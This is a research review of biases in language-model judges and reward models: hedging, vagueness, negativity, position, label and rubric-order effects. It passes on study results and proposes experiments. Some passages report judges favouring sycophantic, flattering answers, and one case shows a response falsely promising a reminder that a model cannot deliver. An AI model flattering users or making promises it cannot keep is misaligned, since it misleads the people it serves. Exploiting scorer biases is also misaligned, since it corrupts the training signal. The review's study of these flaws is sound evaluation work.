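Accuracy measures agreement with the datasets' labels, so it does not show which attributes influence the judges' choices. To study that, Cao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its answers about the attributes. On a scale where the average attribute has a weight of 1, calibration had a weight of 1.94, acknowledgment of limitations 1.04, assertiveness and qualification 0.64 each, and hedging 0.57. These figures give the size of each weight but not its direction, so hedging counted for less than most attributes but could have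 helped or hurt. The researchers do report that calibration helped.

Neither set of figures shows that adding a qualification would raise a response's score. Of the 87 attributes, 84 have an accuracy above 50%, including difficulty (60.2%) and a tendency to moralise (57.8%), though few people want answers that are harder to read and more preachy. More likely, fuller responses tend to win and contain more of nearly everything, so many attributes are associated with winning even if they don't help a response win.

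The results also combine very different datasets. The more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. Because coverage varies, the figures for assertiveness and hedging may come from largely different pairs. Isolating the effect of a qualification would require pairs of responses that differ only in that qualification.

### Do scorers notice when there is nothing to check?

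Scorers may penalise visible signs of doubt but fail to detect when an answer makes no checkable claims, which would explain most of these findings. The first part has good support for reward models, which in Fein and colleagues' tests usually penalised a hedge whether or not they could identify the right answer. The second part fits the preference for vague answers, but there is evidence against it for model judges.

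Of the 23 cases that Cao and colleagues publish in full, two pair an answer that commits to something with one that does not. In one, a user asks for the best home workout routine. One response lists exercises, and the other says the routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. In the other case, a user asks how to care for themselves after a tooth extraction. One response gives brief advice about flossing and avoiding a dry mouth, and the other only refers the user to a health professional.

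| Case | Judges who found the committed answer more specific | Judges who chose the uncommitted answer | People who chose the uncommitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home workout | 21 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 1 of 7 |
| Tooth extraction | 17 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 7 |

None of the judges consistently rated the uncommitted answer as more specific, though the other four in the dental case gave no consistent answer. Many judges chose the uncommitted answer anyway, so they could recognise the lack of detail but did not treat it as decisive. This seems to hold across the whole collection. When two judges chose different winners but each gave a consistent answer about specificity, they agreed on which response was more specific about 92% of the time.

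The dental case also complicates the claim that scorers penalise visible doubt. Eighteen judges found the referral more uncertain, and at least ten of them must have chosen it, since only eight judges chose the other answer. Caution can be a merit when the question is medical and the specific advice might be wrong. In a third case, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes. One response explains its limitations and offers to help set an alarm, while the other promises to send the reminder. The judges split 10 to 11, although a language model without a timer could not keep that promise.

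The researchers chose nearly all of the 23 cases because judges disagreed about them, so the cases do not show how often judges favour uncommitted answers. The judges also compared specificity in a separate prompt, and a judge that notices vagueness when asked about it may overlook it when choosing a winner. The explanation therefore needs at least revising for model judges, which can detect the missing detail but often give it little weight. The question is open for reward models, because nobody can ask them about specificity. An experimenter could instead train a small classifier to tell specific answers from vague ones using the hidden state at the last token. If the classifier succeeded but the reward model still scored vague answers higher, the reward head would have access to the information but give it too little weight.

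A better test would vary doubt and specificity independently. Suppose that step three of a proof fails when n = 0, and that each reply begins with "The proof is elegant."

| | Specific criticism | Vague criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | Having read it twice, I think step three fails when n = 0. | Having read it twice, I think one step needs more attention. |
| Doubtful opening | I'm not sure, but I think step three fails when n = 0. | I'm not sure, but I think one step needs more attention. |

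The two openings have the same number of words, so length could not explain a difference between the rows. A scorer that responds only to visible doubt would give both replies in the top row about the same score and both replies in the bottom row a lower one. It would therefore score the neutral vague criticism above the doubtful specific one, even though only the specific one shows the student where to look. If most scorers reliably scored the doubtful specific criticism higher across many such sets, the explanation would be wrong.

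Repeating the test with a valid step three would show whether the vague criticism scores higher because it is hard to prove wrong. The specific criticism would then be false, so a scorer that can check the proof should rate the vague one higher. If the scorer also rates the vague one higher when the specific one is true, avoiding errors cannot be the reason. Another version could add topics such as notation and structure to the vague reply. If vague replies scored higher only in that version, the scorers would be rewarding breadth, as the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment may have done.

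## How scorers weigh praise against criticism

Scorers do not seem to share a general negativity bias, a tendency to give a fault more weight than a merit of equal size. In the experiments below, language models leaned towards the negative when they had to sort texts into two classes. They leaned towards the positive when they rated gains and losses one at a time, and mostly in neither direction when one prompt listed them together. The evidence about mixed evaluations is indirect, because none of these experiments measured how much weight scorers give each half of a sentence such as "The proof is elegant, but step three fails".

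Such a bias could distort favourability scores, quality scores or both. A judge has a bias in reading if it rates the sentence as less favourable to the proof than people do. A reward model has a bias in rewarding if it scores a reply lower for containing criticism.

### What counts as a negativity bias

Suppose a judge rates how favourable a text is to a proof. It gives +3 to "The proof is elegant" and −3 to "Step three fails" (invented values). The rating of the two together can be written as

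mixture = (1 − w) · merit + w · fault,

where w is the weight of the fault. Simple averaging means w = 0.5, which gives a rating of 0. A judge with a negativity bias has a w above 0.5. If w = 0.75, the mixture gets 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.5.

A rating of −1.5 is not evidence of bias by itself. If the judge had rated the failed step −6 on its own, simple averaging would also produce −1.5, because the fault would be larger than the merit. An experimenter therefore has to have the judge rate each clause alone before estimating w. The experimenter also has to average over clause orders and connectives, since "but" adds weight to whatever follows it.

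Even a high w can be correct, because one failed step invalidates a proof, however elegant the rest is. A fairer test uses two points that don't override each other, such as an elegant argument and clumsy notation.

### Yes-or-no answers and graded ratings

The answer format can change how favourably a model rates a text. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five language models act as survey respondents and judge 213 news headlines. In one condition, the models rated each headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), and ratings of 4 or more counted as positive. In the other conditions, they had to choose between two answers.

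| Answer format | Share of positive judgments |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| K or L, with the meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" (Yes = positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (No = positive) | 59.3% |

The drop from 39.9% to 24.6% looks like a negativity bias, and a preference for one letter cannot explain it. But the last row reverses the pattern. The models tended to answer "No", so asking whether a headline was negative produced mostly positive judgments. The question and the meaning of "No" changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

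Lu and colleagues also had eight people's ratings of the same headlines. Compared with those ratings, the models' graded ratings showed no systematic lean, while their binary answers leaned negative, with a margin of error that nearly included zero. The effect also appeared when the models judged 210 statements about social and political values. Support fell from 74.5% on a graded scale to 60.7% with yes-or-no answers, and to 58.7% when the answers were digits and 0 meant support.

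One possible explanation is that a two-way choice puts the cutoff for "positive" above the middle of the scale, so that a text worth a 4 out of 6 is labeled negative. This would affect mixed evaluations more than other texts, because many of them belong near the middle. A preference for "No" could also distort scores from rubrics that use True/False criteria. For example, a judge might too often mark "The reply acknowledges what works in the proof" as false. The designer could check for this by also asking whether the reply fails to acknowledge what works.

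A two-way choice also complicates the result for the film-review snippet "light, cute and forgettable", which two models labelled negative although the reference label was positive. One of them, GPT-5.4 mini, called the overall assessment "dismissive and unfavorable". According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". The reference label came from Rotten Tomatoes, whose "fresh" or "rotten" mark applies to the whole review, and the critic may have liked the film for reasons the snippet leaves out. The models' answer is therefore weak evidence of a negativity bias, because "negative" may be the better reading of those four words.

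### Averaging fits groups of texts better than single texts

*Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) used tweets for which human annotators had separately recorded the emotions and the overall valence, meaning how positive the tweet was on a scale from 0 to 1. Tweets labeled "anger" scored 0.202 higher on average when they were also labeled "joy", and tweets labeled "joy" scored 0.199 lower when they were also labeled "anger". Tweets with both labels therefore averaged about halfway between the other two groups, as simple averaging (a w of 0.5) would predict.

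Single tweets were much less predictable. Öhman and Mohammad tested a simple program that learned how positive or negative each emotion usually was and averaged the values for each tweet. Among tweets that people had found clearly positive or clearly negative, the program got 33.6% wrong when a tweet's emotion labels conflicted and 2.7% wrong otherwise. Tweets with conflicting labels made up 9.0% of this group but 54.8% of the errors.

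A version that learned a value for each exact combination of labels did about equally well. When a text expresses both joy and anger, which one prevails depends on the text's content, so the labels alone can't determine it. For the same reason, no single value of w is likely to fit every mixed evaluation, even for an unbiased scorer.

Forcing a choice also excludes "neutral or mixed", which is a legitimate answer. Annotators put 38.2% of the tweets with conflicting labels in that class, compared with 16.4% of the other tweets.

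In a second experiment, students judged words as positive, negative, both or neither, first alone and later in a sentence. Of the words they had judged to be both, 39.2% were judged positive in the sentence, 34.9% negative and 13.9% still both. The researchers wrote the sentences and often gave a word contrasting contexts, which may explain why the split between positive and negative was nearly even. The split therefore doesn't show that people have no lean towards the negative.

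### Rating merits and faults alone or together

Research on money is a closer parallel to weighing merits and faults of equal size, because a £10 gain and a £10 loss are equal by definition. When people choose between gambles, they usually give losses more weight than equal gains. The standard estimate is 2.25 times as much weight, and a recent meta-analysis estimated 1.96 times.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each prompt contained one amount, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 on average, but losses of the same size at only about −26. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

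When Marks and Vollberg listed all the amounts in one prompt, the asymmetry mostly disappeared in both models they tested this way. GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. When all nine models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, well below the estimates for people.

Separate prompts also made the ratings less sensitive to the amount. In both models, a rating's strength grew roughly as the amount raised to a power of 0.2 or less, so they would rate a loss ten times as large at most about 1.6 times as bad. When one prompt listed all the amounts, GPT-5 nano's power was 0.98, so it would rate the larger loss about 9.5 times as bad. If the same holds for criticism, a judge that grades remarks one at a time may treat a missing citation almost as severely as a failed step.

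These results also show how rating clauses separately can distort estimates of w. Suppose a judge weighs elegance and a failed step equally when they appear together and gives the mixture a 0, but gives the elegance an inflated +6 and the failure −3 when it rates each alone. Solving 6(1 − w) − 3w = 0 gives w = 0.67, which looks like a negativity bias but comes entirely from the separate ratings. Having the judge rate both clauses and the mixture in one prompt should reduce the distortion. The experiment concerned feelings about money, though, so the size of the distortion for texts is unknown.

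### Where models process good and bad news

Differences in how a model processes negative and positive text could in principle give faults more weight. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared prompts such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" with versions about an acceptance and with neutral versions. In three small models, Venkatesh copied the hidden states from an emotional prompt into the processing of the neutral one, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer most changed the next-word prediction. That layer was typically 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news.

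Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect, while recognizing a warm response requires more context. Early detection does not imply greater weight in the score, because a reward head computes the score from the final layer's output, which both kinds of content can affect.

In two of the three models, predictions shifted further for bad news than for good news, but the two shifts are not comparable. Venkatesh measured them with a positive list that included "congratulations" and "thrilled" and a negative list that included "okay", "noted" and "fine". Because the lists are not exact opposites, equal shifts in emotion could produce unequal numbers. Some judges also heavily penalized an inserted "not", but this does not show a negativity bias either, because "not" reverses the meaning of good and bad statements alike.

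### How reward models score positive and negative words

Whether reward models respond more to positive or negative words depends partly on the question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000. The researchers matched these scores with a dictionary that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to +5.

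When the question asked for something great, positive words generally scored higher, as they should. In eight of the ten models, a one-point difference in sentiment also changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models showed the same pattern when the question asked for the "best" thing. When it asked for the "worst" thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five models showed the reversal.

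A likely explanation is that reward models distinguish more finely between suitable answers than between unsuitable ones. Nearly every negative word is a bad answer to a question asking for the greatest thing, so there is little reason to rank "bad" against "horrible". The overall distribution of scores fits this explanation. One three-billion-parameter model gave its highest score, 3.4, to "freedom", about 10 points above the average token. Its lowest-scoring token, a fragment of computer code, was less than 5 points below the average.

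Christian and colleagues suggest another cause. Annotators usually choose the better of two responses, which may teach reward models more about differences between good responses than between bad ones. Researchers could test this by collecting a second set of labels in which annotators choose the worse response.

The researchers compare their result with a known effect in people. Suppose one holiday has several exciting features and several serious drawbacks, while another is unremarkable. People tend to pick the first holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel, because merits count for more in choosing and faults count for more in rejecting. The first holiday resembles an elegant but broken proof in that it has both strong merits and serious faults, and even people weigh these differently depending on the question.

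This suggests that when a student asks about a proof, "What works best here?" might make a reward model more sensitive to the wording of praise, and "What is the worst problem?" to the wording of criticism. "Please check my proof" does not clearly favour either. However, one-word answers are very different from feedback, and they cannot show how a reward model combines a merit with a fault.

Some noncommittal words, such as "depends", scored well as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, so a high score does not always mean that a word's sentiment fits the question. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For "best", this happened in all ten models, though the effect was less widespread after the researchers accounted for sentiment. An experimenter comparing words such as "elegant" and "flawed" should match them for frequency, or the difference in score may reflect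 how common the words are more than their sentiment.

### Agreement and positive tone

Model judges often favour sycophantic answers, which agree with the user's stated opinion. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this on 100 questions that express an opinion, using the paired-rewrite method from their vagueness test. The same three model judges favoured the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, though they disagreed with people about many individual pairs.

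This preference for agreement differs from a preference for praise because it can favour either half of a mixed evaluation. One of the questions was "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and a sycophantic answer agrees by criticising modern art. Similarly, a sycophantic reply praises a student's proof if the student says "I think this is airtight" and criticises it if the student says "I think this is a mess".

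The rewrites could also flatter the user. An illustrative example in the paper tells the user that they are "absolutely right" to ask and calls the question "insightful". The experiment does not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of compliments, and a judge might respond to only one of them. An experimenter could separate them by comparing "Good question, but I disagree" with a plain "I agree".

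Yin and colleagues used 500 science questions to test whether emotional tone leads judges to favour positively framed answers over correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 86.4% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 86.2% and Gemma 4 26B A4B 78.9%. They report no accuracy for the same answers without the change in tone, so an unknown share of the errors may be ordinary mistakes about science.

The results of warning the judges are inconclusive. A warning about sentiment raised Claude's accuracy to 90.8% and Gemma's to 81.2%, but left gpt-oss's at 86.0%. In a separate condition, Claude reviewed its first verdict for bias. Its accuracy was 89.8% when the instructions named sentiment and 90.2% when they mentioned only bias in general, so the review may have corrected errors unrelated to tone.

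### Mixed evaluations in peer review

Peer reviews of scientific papers are natural mixed evaluations, since reviewers list strengths and weaknesses and then recommend a decision. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, tested GPT-4o as a meta-reviewer, which combines the reviews into one assessment. The model received each paper with its reviews and the authors' reply, and gave the paper an overall score from 1 to 10. The test used 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

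The researchers changed one feature at a time and compared the new score with the original. They did this with three prompts, which asked for only an overall score, an assessment with brief justifications, or a separate score for each aspect of quality.

| Change | Overall score alone | Brief justifications | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review's verdict becomes "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
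| A review becomes hostile | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| A review gains false criticisms | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| The paper gains typos and loses its organisation | +0.32 | +0.47 | +0.06 |

*Average change in GPT-4o's overall score for the paper.*

An explicit verdict affected the score much more than hostile or false criticism did, but only under some prompts. It lowered the score by 1.65 points when GPT-4o gave a single number and had almost no effect when GPT-4o also scored separate aspects. Li and colleagues treat the drop as an error, because a meta-reviewer should discount a verdict that the rest of the review does not support. A small drop might still be reasonable, since a verdict shows how seriously the reviewer takes the listed faults. A closing remark in feedback on a proof, such as "so the proof is invalid", might likewise affect a judge more than the balance of praise and criticism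 before it.

GPT-4o raised the paper's score when the criticism was harsh (middle rows), but damaging the paper itself raised the score by similar amounts (last row), so it is doubtful that the harshness caused the increase. GPT-4o had written all the edits, and Li and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own text. They did not test a harmless rewrite, so their results cannot separate the effect of rewriting from that of the hostility or the false claims.

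A judge can also give too little weight to a fault because it fails to detect it. When GPT-4o reviewed papers directly, removing important details of the method lowered its overall rating by an average of only 0.07 points out of 10. This differs from discounting a fault stated in the review, such as "step three fails".

Other automated reviewers differ widely in how much they criticise. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) compared five systems with human reviews of 600 papers. They collected the flaws any reviewer raised, had a language model check each one against the paper, and counted how many of the critical flaws each review caught. They also recorded how often each reviewer, when commenting on originality, called the work novel.

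| Reviewer | Critical flaws caught | Remarks calling the work novel |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31% | 62% |
| Reviewer2 | 64% | not given here |
| DeepReview | 35% | 41% |
| SEA | 20% | 83% |

SEA's reviews listed fewer critical flaws than human reviews and described work as novel more often, while DeepReview's listed slightly more flaws and were much more sceptical about novelty. A bias common to all language models would not explain these differences. The systems' different training and prompts seem to matter more.

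Human reviewers also caught a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points. None of the five systems showed a reliable difference. Part of the human result is unsurprising, because those reviews helped determine which papers the conferences rejected. The comparison also covers only how these systems write reviews, which may not match how the same models would score someone else's.

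### Task and format or one general bias

The strongest evidence against one general negativity bias is that the direction of the bias reversed while the content stayed the same. Lu and colleagues used the same headlines, but the share of positive judgments ranged from 23% to 59%. Marks and Vollberg used the same amounts of money, but one model went from favouring gains to favouring losses. There could still be a small constant bias as well. The K-or-L condition is the best evidence for one, because its neutral letters rule out a preference for "No". But graded ratings of the same headlines showed no such bias, so it would have to be specific to two-way choices.

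The evidence on rewarding responses is thinner, because most of it confuses praise with something else, such as agreement, suitability or model-written text. A fair comparison needs cases in which praise is correct and cases in which criticism is correct. Suppose a student asks about step three, and a reward model scores two replies for a sound proof and the same two for a flawed one (invented scores):

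| Proof | "Step three holds." | "Step three fails." |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The reward model gives favourable replies an average of 1.7 and critical ones 1.1, a difference of 0.6 for praise. It gives correct replies an average of 1.8 and incorrect ones 1.0, a difference of 0.8 for accuracy. On the flawed proof, these effects oppose each other, so the true criticism scores only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 higher than the false praise. If the effect of praise were larger than the effect of accuracy, the false praise would score higher.

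Repeating the test with the questions "What works in this proof?" and "What is wrong with it?" would show whether the preference for praise depends on the question. The experimenter could also compare model judges' yes-or-no verdicts with their graded scores. If the preference held in all these tests, that would be good evidence of a general bias. Adding "The proof is elegant" to every reply would then show whether the result extends to mixed evaluations.

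## Order effects that come from the judging prompt

A judge's apparent preference between two wordings can come from the layout of its prompt. Suppose an experimenter asks a judge to compare "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" with "Step three fails, but the proof is elegant", always in that order. A judge that favours the first option it is shown will seem to prefer sentences that end with the criticism. Labels such as "A" and "B", the layout of a rubric and the order of options in the user's question can also produce effects that look like a preference about wording.

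### Swapping the candidates and judging again

The table shows how the standard swap test detects such a judge. It uses invented results for two judges on 100 pairs of feedback. In each pair, one version ends with the fault and the other with the praise.

| Choice when fault-last is on top | Choice when praise-last is on top | Interpretation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-last | Fault-last | Consistent preference for fault-last | 60 | 10 |
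| Praise-last | Praise-last | Consistent preference for praise-last | 10 | 10 |
| Fault-last | Praise-last | First place both times | 10 | 60 |
| Praise-last | Fault-last | Second place both times | 5 | 5 |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie | 10 | 10 |
| Tie in one order only | | Inconsistent | 5 | 5 |

Excluding the last row, both judges choose the fault-last version in 70 pairs when it is shown first, so testing only that order would not distinguish them. When the praise-last version is shown first, judge 1 still chooses fault-last in 65 pairs, but judge 2 in only 15. Averaged over the two runs, judge 1 favours fault-last by 67.5 to 17.5. Judge 2 chooses each version 42.5 times, so its apparent preference for fault-last disappears.

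Choosing the same place twice is not always a sign of a preference for that place. A judge that flipped a coin would choose first place twice in about 25 pairs and second place twice in another 25. The difference between the two counts is therefore as important as their sum. If a judge must always choose, and F and S are the shares of pairs in which it chooses first or second place twice, it chooses first place in a share of

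0.5 + (F − S)/2

of all its verdicts. A judge with equal F and S has no overall position bias, however many of its verdicts depend on the order.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far this share was from 0.5 for 21 judges on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the bias, because the two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both had a repeat reliability above 0.95.

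Overall accuracy can also hide order effects. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a judge's preference changes with the order of the candidates, only one of its two verdicts is right. Swapping the candidates can therefore change many verdicts without lowering accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues used a narrower measure. They put the better response first, then swapped the two and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The losses ranged from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This measure detects a preference for the first response but can miss a preference for the second, because a judge that always chose the second would start with no correct verdicts.

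### The favoured place depends on the layout

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the source text could reverse a judge's preference. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian at about a tenth of their length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders, with the article either before or after them.

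| Judge | Article first: first place twice | Article first: second place twice | Article last: first place twice | Article last: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations, all except GPT-4o-mini with the article first. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall bias with the article last, but the order of the summaries still determined its verdict in nearly a quarter of the pairs. This suggests that a judge comparing two pieces of feedback might favour whichever is closer to the student's proof in the prompt.

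Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't easily tell the candidates apart. The evidence is indirect, and pairs whose verdict depended on order were barely more similar than pairs with a consistent winner. If the suggestion is right, tests of clause order are especially vulnerable to position bias, since the two versions contain the same words.

Letting judges declare a tie did not eliminate order effects by itself. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same position in both orders in 27.1% of pairs when it had to pick a winner. With a tie option, this fell to 12.8%, but in another 26.4% of pairs it declared a tie in only one of the two orders, so its total inconsistency rose to 39.2%.

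Order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test on chat responses. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them and the one shown first both times in one. The other 113 followed neither pattern. A judge that passes a swap test on general chat may therefore fail one on feedback about proofs.

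Order can also affect a model's decisions even when the model doesn't consistently favor one position. In a test of models as legal decision-makers, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The researchers compared these rates with how consistent the models were when shown no arguments, and concluded that neither random variation nor a consistent position bias explained the changes.

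### Labels that look like positions

The letters attached to options can also affect a model's answers. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 whether film-review snippets were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model labelled 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

A preference for the letter B was the only explanation that fit all three of Papadatos and Freedman's results. The model first appeared biased towards positive answers, but it favoured "Negative" when they changed the options to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". When they also moved option B to the top, the model still favoured it, which ruled out a preference for the last option.

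With the labels "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", the model got 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones right. Half the snippets were positive, so overall accuracy was about 86%, up from about 58%. The remaining lean towards "Negative" could come from the word itself, its position as the second option, or its letter. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the case shows how a label preference can be mistaken for a bias about praise and criticism.

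Swapping the order of two candidates usually swaps their labels too, because the first one is always labeled A. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the effects of position and label in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which return choices and probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Each model compared 1,500 pairs of texts on each of three tasks, with every combination of position and label.

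Let p(1A) be the probability that a model chooses a text when it is first and has the label A, and define p(1B), p(2A) and p(2B) in the same way. The effects are

first place = [p(1A) + p(1B) − p(2A) − p(2B)]/2

label B = [p(1B) + p(2B) − p(1A) − p(2A)]/2.

| Task | Effect | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier text | First place | −2.3 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| Funnier text | Label B | +3.9 | −8.6 | −1.5 |
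| More helpful response | First place | −2.3 | −0.1 | −4.4 |
| More helpful response | Label B | −1.6 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Better summary | First place | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Better summary | Label B | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |

*Change in the probability of choosing a text, in percentage points.*

Jev favoured the option in second place on every task. Perplexity Decider favoured the first option for humour and the second for helpfulness, even though repeating an identical request almost never changed its choice. Position hardly affected Clef Flash's choices, but the label it favoured changed between tasks.

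An ordinary swap test compares p(1A) with p(2B), and subtracting the second formula from the first gives the first-place effect minus the label-B effect. In such a test, Clef Flash would therefore have seemed to favour first place by 8.6 points for humour and second place by 8.2 points for summaries, although both results came from the labels. Averaging over the swap still cancels the bias, because each text appears once in first place as A and once in second place as B, but the experimenter can't tell whether position or label caused it.

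### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

A judge that grades one response at a time sees no second candidate, but its prompt may still contain lists whose order could affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with rubrics that described each score from 1 to 5. They used ten orders: the list 1-2-3-4-5, its reverse, and every rotation of both. Each score appeared in each position twice, so a judge unaffected by position would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

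When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score at the bottom of the list 31.4% of the time and the one at the top 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the one at the top more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the bottom. GPT-OSS-120B stayed within about a point of 20% for both. The usual list runs from the lowest score to the highest, so a preference for the bottom could look like leniency and a preference for the top like severity.

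The second experiment used prompts that ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu and colleagues varied each criterion's position in the list and tested whether its average score changed. They ran 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion across a set of stories and a set of summaries, and position had a significant effect in 58 of them.

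The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap for any criterion was 0.80. These figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because choosing the two most extreme positions picks up some random variation. The tests also don't completely isolate position, because moving a criterion changes which scores the judge has already written before scoring it, and those earlier scores could influence the new one.

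A rubric for feedback on a proof might ask whether the reply identifies the failed step, acknowledges what works and suggests a repair. A judge might grade the criticism differently after giving the reply a high score for acknowledging merits. If an experimenter changed the rubric between tests of two clause orders, they could mistake this effect for an effect of clause order.

Such differences can change which response wins. Xu and colleagues compared average scores over the ten score orders with averages from ten runs of the standard order, and the top response out of four changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, had a different winner for 21% to 38% of prompts, so not every change reflects a systematic preference for a position. Many responses probably had close scores, so small shifts could reorder them.

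### Options inside the user's question

Swapping candidates doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model, but its input includes the user's question, and the order of options there can affect the score. Fein and colleagues tested this with questions that ended in a list of options, such as "The answer is either 48, 51, 53, or 57." They put the correct option first or last in the list, kept the answer itself the same, and checked how often each reward model gave the correct answer the highest score.

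| Reward model | Grade-school maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

*Gap in accuracy between the two positions of the correct option, in percentage points.*

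Across all questions, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the four newer models tended to favour the first. The newer models' gaps ranged from 0 to 24.3 points, and both extremes came from Skywork-Llama-8B, so a single figure for a reward model's position bias would be misleading.

Fein and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on conventional multiple-choice questions varied as the correct option moved from A to D. The standard deviation was 15.0 to 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 0.8 to 17.2 for the newer models. Because the first option was always labeled A, some of this variation could come from a preference for a letter, which the version without letters rules out.

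A student's question can also contain a list, as in "Is this proof elegant, flawed or both?" A reward model might give a higher score to a reply that begins with whichever quality the question mentions first. Nobody appears to have tested this, but an experimenter could easily mistake the effect for a preference for putting praise or criticism first. To guard against this, the experimenter could also ask "Is this proof flawed, elegant or both?" and average the results.

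### What balanced ordering removes

Swapping two candidates covers every order, but with more than two, experimenters often rotate the list so that each item occupies each position once. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that this can leave some order effects in the average.

With three replies x, y and z, the rotations are xyz, yzx and zxy, and x comes before y in two of them. If a judge favours x whenever it precedes y, rotation alone will not cancel the advantage. Adding the reversed orders zyx, xzy and yxz cancels it, because x then precedes y in three of the six orders.

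For an even number of items, a design known as a Williams square achieves this balance without extra runs. The four sentences with "but" and "although" from the earlier test, labelled a to d, would need only these orders:

- a, b, d, c
- b, c, a, d
- c, d, b, a
- d, a, c, b

In a set of four Williams orders of four sentences, each sentence occupies each place once, precedes every other sentence twice and follows it twice, and every pair is adjacent equally often. On multiple-choice questions with six options, Yuan and Yuan found that averaging over six rotations left 13.5% of the variation that order caused in Qwen3.8-27B's answers, while averaging over six Williams orders left 5.2%. Williams orders also left the least variation for all five judges that compared sets of four responses.

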